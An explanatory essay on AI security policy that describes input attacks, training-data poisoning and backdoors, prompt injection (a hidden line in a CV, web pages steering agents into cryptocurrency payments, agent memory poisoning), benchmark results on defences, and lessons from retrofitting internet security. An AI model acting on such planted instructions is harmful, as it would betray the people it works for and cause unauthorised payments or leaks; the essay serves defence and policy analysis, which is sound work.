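# Government and industry cooperation on AI security, and the case for acting early

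## What can go wrong with AI systems, and who can prevent it

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems from manipulation, theft and sabotage, and of protecting other systems from attacks that use AI. It began as a small academic specialty called adversarial machine learning. Researchers worked out how to fool image classifiers and corrupt the data a classifier learns from, and the systems they studied did narrow jobs such as recognising objects or flagging fraud. The subject became much bigger with large language models, which produce text by prediction. Companies now turn these models into agents by connecting them to email, payment systems and software tools and letting them act. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on expert interviews and a workshop, treats agent control, the protection of valuable models and AI-assisted hacking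 as parts of one field.

A few private companies develop frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Governments know more than those companies about the foreign intelligence services that want the models. Banks, hospitals and power companies have to deal with the effects of whatever models are deployed. How these parties might cooperate, and whether they gain by starting early, depends first on what can go wrong.

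### Three separate problems

An attacker can manipulate an AI system into giving a wrong answer or taking an action its owner didn't want. A thief can copy the model weights, the file of numbers produced by training, and run the model without the developer's permission. Someone can also use a capable model to find flaws in ordinary software faster than the owners fix them.

Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. Securing a model's weights does not stop the model from acting on a malicious email, and making it harder to fool also makes it more worth stealing. AI-assisted hacking can hit a water company that has never bought an AI product. The problems are still linked, because thieves who have the weights can study the model for as long as they like and compute inputs that fool it. Thieves have already shown interest. Gekker and colleagues cite the conviction of a former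 Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs under stolen identities.

### How the attacks on AI systems work

An input attack feeds a system material crafted to make it produce errors. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, uses a stop sign as an example. A developer shows a learning algorithm thousands of pictures of stop signs, and the algorithm extracts patterns of pixels that tend to go with the label, such as large areas of red and the shapes of the letters. On the road, the system searches each camera image for those patterns, and it has no concept of a sign to use when they are missing. An attacker can break the patterns with a few pieces of tape, so that the system identifies the stop sign as a green light. On a digital image, the change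 can be too small for a human eye to see.

Finding the right change is easiest for an attacker who has the model, because they can use standard optimisation methods. An attacker without it can train a copy on similar data and attack that, since a change that fools one model often fools the other. If that isn't possible, the attacker can use trial and error. Comiter argued that the attacker has the inherent advantage because the developer's finite training set cannot cover an unlimited supply of artificial variations.

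The tape demonstration dates from 2018. The input attack that matters most in 2026 is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a language model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there, gives the example of a recruiter's tool. The developer writes an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the software joins the candidate's CV to that instruction and gives the model one continuous text. If the candidate has added a line in invisible type telling the model to approve the CV, nothing marks the developer's line as a command and the candidate's as material to assess. The model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including the candidate's hidden line.

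The attacker needs no access to the system and only has to publish a web page. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer visiting AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, while the system is still learning. Comiter's toy example is a door camera that should admit Alice and refuse Bob. The attacker adds photographs of Bob to the training images labelled "Alice", so the system learns to identify Bob as Alice and lets him in. A subtler attacker installs a backdoor, so that the system works normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker has chosen. The attacker may alter the stored data, influence what data the developer collects, or break in and replace the finished model file with a doctored one. Training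 sets often contain millions of samples, many from public sources, so nobody checks them all.

The poisoning cases Comiter cited were research demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), a news report, describes how four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July. One method was a newer form of poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts what an agent has stored in memory for later use. This does not affect training, but the delay between planting the corrupted data and the resulting harm is similar.

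These problems differ from ordinary software bugs, which are usually mistakes at a particular place in the code that a programmer can correct with a patch. David C uses SQL injection as a comparison. In that attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page, and programmers can stop it with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between commands and data to enforce. The stop sign example also has no faulty line of code to correct, because the system is doing what its training produced. Comiter pointed out that security flaws are usually unknown but easy to fix once found, whereas these are widely known but have no available fix.

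### Comiter's argument, seven years on

Comiter's report is an early statement of the whole case for acting in advance. He argues that better programming will not remove the weakness in AI systems, because it lies in how they learn. Important parts of society are adopting the systems anyway, so policy should be in place before society depends on them. He proposed a compliance programme for government and high-risk uses, and the blunter measure of limiting how far anyone relies on AI.

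His account of adoption is specific about who would suffer. An image that slips past a content filter sets off no alarm, so a social network may not learn that it is under attack. Armed forces tend to share expensive datasets, and one corrupted dataset would then compromise every system trained on it. Companies that all rent the same model face the same exposure. (He added that an attack can also protect people, as when someone from a persecuted minority wears patterned glasses to defeat a government's face recognition.)

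Comiter based his case for acting early on the history of the internet and social media. He conceded that better planning might not have entirely prevented their security failures, but said that prevention would certainly have been easier than repair. The analogy is plausible, but he asserted this conclusion without comparing the costs of prevention and repair.

Dempsey (2021) disputed how new the problem was. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI models are software and that their weaknesses are, in key ways, a subset of ordinary cyber vulnerabilities, which existing channels for reporting and managing flaws should handle. Comiter had held that existing toolkits could not solve the problem. They disagreed less than this suggests, because Comiter was describing a kind of flaw that patches do not remove, while Dempsey was mostly concerned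 with which people and procedures should deal with it. Dempsey too saw "no silver bullet", and Comiter accepted that many attacks begin with conventional hacking, for instance to steal a dataset.

In the summer of 2022, Dempsey asked a workshop of experts about the objection that attackers had little use for AI's vulnerabilities. *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* (Dempsey, 2023) reports that participants from industry and government agreed that the vulnerabilities were real and that work on them should begin while new systems were still being designed. Some noted that digital systems had so many other weaknesses that attackers did not yet prefer to get in through AI. The objection was fair, but the payment scams of 2026 suggest that it has weakened since.

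### Where defences against prompt injection stand

David C, an official adviser, thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated, and he warns buyers against any product said to "stop" it. He advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and to limit the damage with ordinary code that the model cannot override. One simple way is to reduce a model's permissions, when it reads text from an outside party, to those that party would have. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's email should then be able to do only what the stranger could.

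Research from 2026 mostly supports him. Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, put a filter in front of it, or restrict what the surrounding system lets it do. Training and filters perform well against a fixed list of known attacks but much worse against an attacker who adapts. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. One purpose-built filter had blocked every fixed attack in a standard test, but adapted attacks got past it 28% of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks aimed at extracting secrets, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

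The most demanding recent test is in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). It has 100 scenarios in which a model does a routine task with software tools while an attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool. The best defender, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and in 66% when the attacker had up to 320. Three older Gemini models resisted in between 1% and 10% of scenarios at the higher limit. Three leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, resisted in 1% each.

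These figures do not measure how often real users come to harm. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside its models, and they chose harmless goals so that a model could not pass merely by recognising something dangerous. But in a smaller test against an older Gemini model with the outer protections on, a weaker attacking model still succeeded within 25 attempts in 6 of 80 scenarios.

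Gemini 4 Argon held out for 150 attempts in every scenario against an older Gemini model, but in only 87% of scenarios against an attacker as capable as itself. A system that scores well on a test may therefore become vulnerable once a stronger attacking model is available. Kurakin and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a test of exploiting software flaws tended to be better at prompt injection. They compared only five attacking models, but if the pattern holds, progress in AI-assisted hacking will also make AI systems easier to manipulate.

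Restrictions outside the model have done better. *AutoDojo* found that some system-level designs still protected against adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reported that, in a small preliminary test, 4.2% of attacks succeeded before the attacker adapted and 2.6% after. In the experiment on secrets, ordinary code checked everything the model sent out, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. That was a favourable case because code can search for a known secret, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier is harder to detect because it looks much like a correct one.

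*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain and published by ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security centre, recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the agencies put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". Yet they also observed that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so organisations already depend on agents more than the advice allows.

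### What each party holds

Only developers can retrain their closed models or change the built-in safeguards, and a few companies hold much of the most important security knowledge. People who understand both machine learning and cybersecurity are scarce everywhere. But developers lack the best information about their most dangerous opponents, state-backed attackers, because it is classified. They also lack the government's legal powers. For example, a commercial background check covers little more than criminal records and past jobs, whereas a government clearance looks into finances and foreign contacts, and a false answer can carry legal penalties.

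Governments have intelligence and powers that can help protect AI developers. They have teams that can imitate a hostile state's attack on a developer's defences, and they can fund protection, provide secure sites and negotiate with other governments. Gekker and colleagues say the strongest protection on RAND's scale of Security Levels requires government help. They disclose that some of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments and could profit from their recommendations. But their explanation for the lack of private investment rests on ordinary economics. Each further layer of protection costs the company more, while much of the benefit goes to the public. In older partnerships, the state was often the main developer and could build in its security requirements from the start. Governments do not make frontier AI, so they have to ask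 companies to meet those requirements, pay them to do so or compel them.

Operators of infrastructure and other services know their own systems. The joint guidance describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments that look legitimate in the records. Preventing this falls to the company, which knows which payments are normal and can decide what the agent may access. Many operators are poorly placed to use this knowledge. A 2025 World Economic Forum survey cited by Gekker and colleagues found that 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. Comiter had also noted that small buyers such as local police forces buy systems off the shelf and have too little market power to insist on strong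 security.

Suppose the attacker reaches that purchasing agent with a planted instruction. The developer can make the model less likely to follow it, but does not know which suppliers the company uses. The company can cap payments, but it cannot retrain the model, and it will not learn that the same text worked on a competitor last week unless someone tells it. In 2023 Dempsey found that organisations rarely shared such information, and Gekker and colleagues describe much the same problem three years later. An intelligence agency may know who wrote the instruction but have no access to the model or the company's accounts. No party can prevent the attack alone, because none can both see and change all the systems involved.

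## Deciding when to act: why early can be cheaper, and when it is not

Developers, governments and infrastructure operators can start building joint defences now, or wait until they know more about the attacks and the remedies. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge explained why choices like this are hard. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

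Collingridge used the car as an example, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 manufacturers could have changed cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later, when the damage was easy to see, cars were very hard to change.

AI security only partly fits this pattern. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) breaks the dilemma into assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and the assumption about knowledge looks weak for AI security. Comiter had described input and poisoning attacks by 2019, and researchers now understand prompt injection in some detail, though they are much less sure which defences will last. A government that acts early on prompt injection is therefore unlikely to be responding to an imaginary harm. The bigger danger is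 that it makes companies pay for a filter that attackers soon learn to get past.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its strongest versions suggest. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, a new kind of engine still emits pollutants that they know how to measure and limit. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where nobody could calculate the risk of a rare disaster precisely, but a fairly small number of competent organisations could build in several layers of protection. Regulators had much more trouble when scientists discovered a new way for an established product to cause harm, as happened in the 1970s with ozone-depleting chemicals.

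If that experience carries over, protecting frontier models from theft is a better candidate for early action than securing every business that uses an AI agent. A few developers with skilled staff hold the most valuable models, so layered precautions are practical even while the risk is hard to measure. Businesses that use agents are far more numerous, and most have no AI security specialist.

### What makes waiting expensive

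The most obvious problem with waiting is that there will be more systems to change. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to protect against the risks. Gekker and colleagues also think the gap between adoption and security readiness is widening.

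The systems also come to rely on one another. Collingridge thought this was the main reason technologies become rigid, because changing one then means changing many others. Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling tool reads patient records and sends staff hours to the payroll software. A new safeguard that stops the tool from reading free-text notes could leave gaps in the schedule, and then in people's pay. Internet routing and connected devices are the usual earlier examples of this difficulty. Comiter wanted operators to keep maps of the datasets and models that their AI systems share, so that they would know at once what else a corrupted dataset had affected. Without such a map, operators would have to work out which systems need changing before they could start a retrofit.

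Contracts and habits also make changes harder. If the hospital has signed a five-year contract for its scheduling tool, it may have to renegotiate before the supplier will change anything. Comiter pointed out that people in many fields share data openly and don't think of it as confidential, so asking them to restrict access to it goes against their habits.

By the time regulators want to act, a technology also has makers and users who will fight to keep it as it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across the public. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe two further obstacles that Collingridge identified. Competing firms work on improving the same product and stop exploring alternatives, and experts who have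 committed themselves to a technology find ways to avoid criticism of it.

Collingridge also studied large projects, including nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. He found that mistakes were slow and expensive to correct in projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A data centre for training frontier models has most of these features and a software filter has almost none, so it makes sense to decide how to secure the building and its hardware before choosing a filter.

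### A cost model with invented numbers

Suppose an industry is about to build 8,000 AI systems. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Building a safeguard into each system at the design stage costs $50,000, and adding it later costs *k* times as much. If *k* is 4, acting early costs 8,000 × $50,000 = $400 million and waiting costs $1.6 billion.

This comparison assumes that the early safeguard works. Let *q* be the probability that it proves wrong and the owners have to replace it with a retrofit. Acting early then costs $400 million for certain, plus a probability *q* of paying another $1.6 billion. If we count in units of the early cost, acting early costs 1 + *qk* on average and waiting costs *k*. Early action is cheaper when

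1 + *qk* < *k*, which means *q* < 1 − 1/*k*.

If a retrofit costs four times as much as an early safeguard (*k* = 4), the early safeguard is worth buying as long as its chance of failing (*q*) is below 75%. It can therefore be worth buying even when it is more likely to fail than to work. If the retrofit costs only 1.5 times as much (*k* = 1.5), the chance of failing has to be below 33%.

Attacks during the wait make early action more attractive. Suppose they cost $50,000 per system on average, or $400 million in total, and a wrong safeguard would prevent none of them. With *k* = 4, waiting now costs $2 billion. Acting early costs $400 million plus a probability *q* of incurring that $2 billion as well, so it is cheaper when *q* is below 1 − 400/2,000, or 80%. With *k* = 1.5, the same losses raise the break-even value from 33% to 60%. Losses from attacks therefore affect the decision most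 when retrofits are cheap.

The simple version leaves out several other things, and some of them favour waiting. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the simple model | Early action wins if *q* is below (*k* = 4) | Early action wins if *q* is below (*k* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 75% | 33% |
| Attacks during the wait cost $50,000 per system | 80% | 60% |
| The retrofit has a 25% chance of being wrong too, and owners must pay for it twice | 80% | 47% |
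| Acting early delays benefits worth $50,000 per system | 50% | Never wins |
| Owners scrap half the systems before the retrofit | 50% | Never wins |

People who argue for early action tend to overlook the last two rows. If a safeguard delays a useful product, the lost benefits count against acting early. Software also has a short life, so owners may replace a system before anyone has to retrofit it.

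The model also assumes that all 8,000 safeguards succeed or fail together. That is about right for a compulsory technical standard, but wrong for an industry in which companies try different safeguards and copy the ones that work. Croy recommended this kind of variety when people know too little to justify committing to one approach.

Finally, the model assumes that a retrofit is always possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that pollution regulators usually started late and then caught up, but it counts this as success only if the environment doesn't suffer a sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. Some AI security failures are irreversible. A developer can improve its defences after a theft, but it can't get the thief to give up a copy of the weights.

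### Do late fixes really cost 100 times more?

The answer depends heavily on *k*, and figures much higher than 4 are common in software engineering, where a popular rule of thumb is that a mistake costs up to 100 times more to fix late than early. If *k* were 100 for AI security, early action would be cheaper on average as long as the safeguard had more than a 1% chance of working.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the claim that delayed fixes cost more to Barry Boehm, a software engineer. He reported the effect in a 1976 paper and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold even before the customer received the software. Boehm also had data suggesting that the cost rose less steeply on small projects.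 Nobody can now check the original figures, because the underlying studies did not publish their data points.

Nearly every later citation that Menzies and colleagues found led back to this book or related work. Their most striking example is a table in a 2004 report on NASA projects, which lists nine sources for the effect. Only Boehm's book contained real project data. Four of the entries were fictitious examples, and the entry with the highest ratio, 1,000 to 1, had no data source.

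Other evidence is mixed. At a series of expert workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times more to fix after delivery than early on, though they did not supply the raw data. At NASA's Johnson centre, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded 47,376 defects. The researchers grouped the defects by the stage in which they arose, and compared how long they took to fix at each later stage. Coding mistakes took a median of 10 minutes to fix at code review, 13 minutes at system testing and 16 minutes at acceptance testing, when users try the software. The only statistically significant increase in the whole analysis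 was for planning mistakes, whose fix time tripled from 8 minutes at the first review to 24 minutes when developers were testing individual units of code.

This is good evidence against using 100 as a general rule, but weaker evidence about retrofits, because the data stop before delivery and retrofits happen afterward. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older studies also reported steep increases before delivery, so some sign of them should have appeared in these data. That's a fair reply to Boehm, but it doesn't address what happens once thousands of customers depend on a product.

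The sample has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Half the projects lasted about two months or less, and the median team had six people. All the projects used a development method meant to catch mistakes early, which came from the institute that employed two of the four researchers. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in very large systems, and in basic architecture that is too expensive to change afterwards, such as the design of an aircraft carrier.

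Correcting the code is also only part of the cost of a retrofit, since someone has to get the correction to every owner and make it work there. Gekker and colleagues list distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost as reasons organisations are slow to adopt existing fixes. These costs depend heavily on where the safeguard sits. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it once for all its customers. Menzies and colleagues report that Facebook could send out a new version of its entire program in 30 minutes every day. Comiter worried about models that run inside cars, drones and weapons, where a customer or even an enemy may have the hardware. For a hosted model, *k* may be close to 1, but for an open-weight model there may be no way to reach the copies.

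None of these ratios measures the cost of retrofitting security to AI systems. The 4 in the cost model is an illustration, and anyone making a real decision would have to estimate *k* separately for each kind of safeguard.

### Making later changes cheaper

Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools and working methods may have reduced the cost of late changes. If so, *k* is partly a design choice, which is close to what Collingridge believed. Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite his dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work, including his proposals for escaping it. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct at little expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open and, when people can't tell what a correction would cost, choosing options with low fixed costs.

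The cost model can show what this is worth. Suppose designers spend an extra $10,000 per system, or $80 million in total, on making safeguards easy to add and replace, and that this cuts *k* from 4 to 1.5. Waiting then costs $680 million ($80 million plus $600 million), down from $1.6 billion. Installing the safeguard early in these flexible systems costs $480 million, plus another $600 million with probability *q*.

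If *q* is below 8%, the flexibility isn't worth buying, and the industry should install only the safeguard. Between 8% and 33%, it should pay for both the safeguard and the flexibility. Above 33%, it should build flexible systems and add the safeguard later. So even someone who doubts every current defence against prompt injection has a reason to spend money at the design stage, for example on routing all of an agent's actions through a single point in the software.

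Croy found a weakness in this advice. Flexibility costs money, and developers can't decide how much of it to pay for unless they can predict how often they will make mistakes and how bad those mistakes will be. But Collingridge had said nobody could make such predictions early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy added that people in a hurry, such as those searching for a cure for AIDS, may reasonably accept less flexibility.

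The objection works against Collingridge's more extreme claims, but it is weaker here because ignorance comes in degrees, as Croy himself said. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of the first cars. Engineers considering AI security have decades of experience with software updates and access controls, so their guesses at the $10,000 and the 1.5 would be informed.

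### The case for waiting, and some replies

A regulator can set a standard before anyone knows what works. Suppose one had required companies to install a filter against prompt injection, and approved products by testing them against a fixed list of attacks. The purpose-built filter in the *AutoDojo* experiments would have passed easily, even though it was weak against adapted attacks. Companies would then have had to keep paying for it, and auditors would have checked that it was switched on.

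Forecasting is hard even for people who see the general problem clearly. Comiter's leading example in 2019 was tape on a stop sign, and the areas he considered most exposed included content filters, the military and law enforcement. A detailed rule based on his report would have covered image classifiers at length but included very little about hidden text in a CV. His broader advice has aged better, because he told organisations to protect their datasets and models, plan for successful attacks, and ask whether AI was suitable for a task at all.

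Rules can also miss their target because "AI" covers so many different things. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts AI among the loosely defined technologies for which a rule may cover too much, too little, or both. Researchers easily worked around legislators' clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

Safeguards can also burden small firms more than large ones. A $50,000 safeguard costs a company with $1 billion in revenue 0.005% of that revenue, but it costs a startup with $500,000 in revenue 10%. Comiter accepted that his compliance programme would have to cover everything from the smallest startups to the largest corporations in a fast-changing field, which is partly why he wanted to make it compulsory only for government and high-risk uses. He also admitted that security can conflict with other aims. Publishing datasets and models lets outsiders check whether a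 system is fair, but it also helps attackers, so he suggested leaving some audits to a trusted third party.

These are serious objections to detailed, permanent rules that apply to everyone, but weaker objections to rules that legislators design with them in mind.

Legislators can give a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. This applies Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions to the law. An expiry date limits how long companies must obey a mistaken rule, although they don't get back what they have already spent. But a company that expects a rule to lapse has a reason to delay complying, and opponents of a good rule know when to lobby against it.

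Legislators can also tie duties to measured capability. For example, a developer might have to strengthen its defences once its model reaches a certain score on a test of exploiting software flaws. Legislators then don't have to predict when this will happen, and a startup with a weaker model has no new duties. They can also agree on the rule while few companies have much to lose from it. But the trigger is only as reliable as the test. Developers might find ways to score just below the threshold, and a model that seemed safe at release can become more dangerous as people build better tools around it. A capability trigger also doesn't stop a business from giving an ordinary model too much access to its bank account.

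For that business, a rule on outcomes would be more useful. It might require that an email from a stranger never cause a purchasing agent to pay a new supplier without a person's approval. The company would decide how to ensure this, and could drop a filter that stopped working. Regulators have used such rules for pollution, where they can measure what comes out of a chimney. Security is harder to measure, because a system that has resisted every attack so far may fail against a better attacker, and some successful attacks set off no alarm. Some small firms would also rather have a list of what to buy than work out their own solution.

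A government could combine these approaches by, for instance, writing an outcome-based rule for payments now and putting an expiry date on any requirement for a particular technique. This would remove much of the risk of setting a standard too early, but the government would still need people who can run the tests and judge the results.

### Resilience and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing their new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the timing of its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They reject two common attitudes: expecting superintelligent AI to overcome every obstacle, and treating existing institutions as fixed and wanting the technology to fit around them.

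They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they worry that preserving the status quo can become a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. If a security requirement keeps a safer car off the road, people get hurt. The table above lists this kind of harm as "delayed benefits".

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on aligning every model or controlling who has one. For the purchasing agent, resilience might mean a cap on payments, a delay during which the bank can reverse them, and staff who still know how to place an order by hand. These measures limit the damage whatever method the attacker uses, so they are unlikely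 to prove the wrong choice, as a particular filter might. They are worth adopting early even if detailed AI standards are premature.

How quickly institutions change also affects how long design changes will stay cheap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. If they are right, many of the most important systems will not be built for years, and designers can wait for better safeguards. Pendleton and colleagues describe much faster adoption in American infrastructure. The two accounts may be compatible if operators adopt AI quickly for some functions and slowly for the most dangerous ones, but a policy that relies on decades of delay looks risky.

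A water company that delays installing AI systems gets more time to secure them, but not to fix its ordinary software. Attackers can use a new model against that software as soon as they can access the model, and open-weight models tend to catch up with the frontier within months.

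## What earlier technologies show about adding security late

Comiter based his case for early action on the history of the internet, and Fatima, in *Safeguarding AI*, also compares AI with connected devices. People have tried to secure both after the fact, with very different results. The share of web page loads that were encrypted rose from a minority to nearly all in about five years, but the domain name system is still mostly unprotected 36 years after a researcher reported its main weakness.

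### Internet routing

The internet consists of about 74,000 independently run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, but BGP has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread to other countries, and YouTube was offline for about two hours. Most such incidents are accidents, but attackers have also used false routes to steal cryptocurrency. Experts had been warning about these weaknesses for more than 25 years when the White House Office of the National Cyber Director published its *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* in 2024.

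In the main fix, a signing system called RPKI, whoever holds a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks have to check announcements against these records and discard any that conflict. Engineers completed the main standards in 2012 and 2013. LACNIC, the Latin American address registry, reports that 14% of routes in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, had a valid record in 2019 and 51% in 2025. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, gives 60% for February 2026.

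Far fewer networks do the checking. APNIC found it at only 26.6% of its measurement points. Publishing a record is easy and carries little risk, but a network that discards announcements may cut off legitimate traffic because of someone else's mistake. Some operators would also have to buy new routers. Their customers would notice little benefit, since the damage from a false route often falls on other companies.

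The 26.6% probably understates the protection, because large carriers matter more than small ones. The White House report cites research finding that 89% of the largest American providers check routes. Kentik, which monitors network traffic, reports in *China Rolls out the ROAs* that invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* found that 70.3% of traffic was already going to valid routes in 2024, when just over half of IPv4 routes had records.

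China then showed how quickly the signing half of the work can be done. Kentik reports that the share of Chinese routes with signed records rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. The national registry published the records for the country's major providers, and a single record for China Mobile accounts for about a fifth of the new entries. The increase took the cooperation of a registry and a few carriers, rather than a campaign to persuade thousands of network operators.

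The United States had reached only 39% by 2024. Its federal government held about a fifth of the IPv4 addresses in the North American registry's region and was slower than the private sector to sign them. One reason was that agencies could not accept the registry's standard contract terms on bankruptcy, indemnification and governing law, so officials and the registry had to negotiate an addendum. Much of the delay had little to do with engineering, as Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found that organisations could secure nearly half of the remaining unsigned IPv4 blocks worldwide with minimal technical effort.

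Even with full adoption of RPKI, an attacker could falsify the path listed in an announcement, because RPKI's basic check covers only which network the announcement starts from. A newer kind of record helps to detect false paths, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found such records for only about 0.5% of networks.

### Domain names

The domain name system (DNS) translates names, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its designers gave computers no way to check whether an answer was genuine. In 1990 a researcher reported that an attacker could plant a false answer in a resolver, the server that looks up names for users and stores the results. Engineers responded with DNSSEC, which attaches digital signatures to the answers, and published it as a proposed standard in January 1997.

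*Calling time on DNSSEC?* (APNIC, 2024) describes the slow adoption of DNSSEC, a system for signing domain names so that their records can be checked. Engineers had to rework the design, and the stable version came out only in 2005. By 2024, owners had signed 9.4% of the million most popular domain names. About a third of users had resolvers that checked signatures, but only 3.2% of lookups were for signed names, so resolvers checked signatures in roughly 1% of lookups.

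Geoff Huston, who wrote the APNIC article, blames the economics. A signature is useful only if every level above the name is signed too and the user's resolver checks it. Many organisations therefore have to do work that brings them little benefit. An application usually can't tell whether the resolver has done the check, so it has to confirm the site's identity another way, which web encryption already provides. In a talk the same year, Huston reasonably asked whether infrastructure security was a market failure. Edward Lewis, a DNS researcher, agreed about the economics in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (2024) but suspected that the design also discouraged adoption.

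APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reports that about 60% of Dutch .nl names had DNSSEC, apparently because of incentives that included payments. But adoption can also go backwards. An APNIC presentation (2025) listed internet providers in Norway and South Africa among those turning signature checks off.

Better tools now exist, and several national registries, including Switzerland's and Sweden's, have automated the step that owners found hardest. But APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) explains that .com, which has 42% of the world's domain names, can't use the automation until ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, approves it. A central authority can therefore delay a retrofit as well as speed it up.

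DNSSEC also provides some of the best evidence that timing matters. In 2012 engineers proposed a way for websites to publish their encryption keys in signed DNS records, so that browsers would no longer need to trust a long list of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a site's identity. Huston thinks the idea might have succeeded in the mid-1990s. By the time it was ready, websites and browsers depended so heavily on certificate authorities that switching seemed too expensive.

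### Web encryption

Web pages originally travelled as plain text, which anyone controlling part of the connection could read or change. Netscape, an early browser company, released a usable encryption system in 1995. Twenty years later most page loads still didn't use it. Site owners had to buy certificates, then install and renew them by hand. The danger was publicly known by 2010, when a browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone on a café's open wireless network take over another customer's Facebook account with a click.

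Several organisations then encouraged websites to adopt encryption. In August 2014 Google began giving encrypted sites a small advantage in its search rankings. In September 2015 Let's Encrypt, a new nonprofit certificate authority, issued its first certificate. It gave certificates away and used software to issue and renew them. Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust funded its launch, and IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, vouched for it so that browsers would accept its certificates. Chrome began labelling some unencrypted pages "Not Secure" in January 2017 and all of them in July 2018.

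*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–45% of the pages Chrome users visited in 2015 were encrypted, rising to 95–99% around 2020. Let's Encrypt's parent organisation, ISRG (2025), uses Firefox data to describe a worldwide rise from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years. Another ISRG letter (2025) gives a starting point of 39% when Let's Encrypt launched, but the rise was steep on any of these measures. Free certificates and Google's changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

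A site owner who switched also benefited immediately, without waiting for anyone else, which is the biggest economic difference from DNSSEC. Customers' passwords were safer, and the site avoided the browser's warning.

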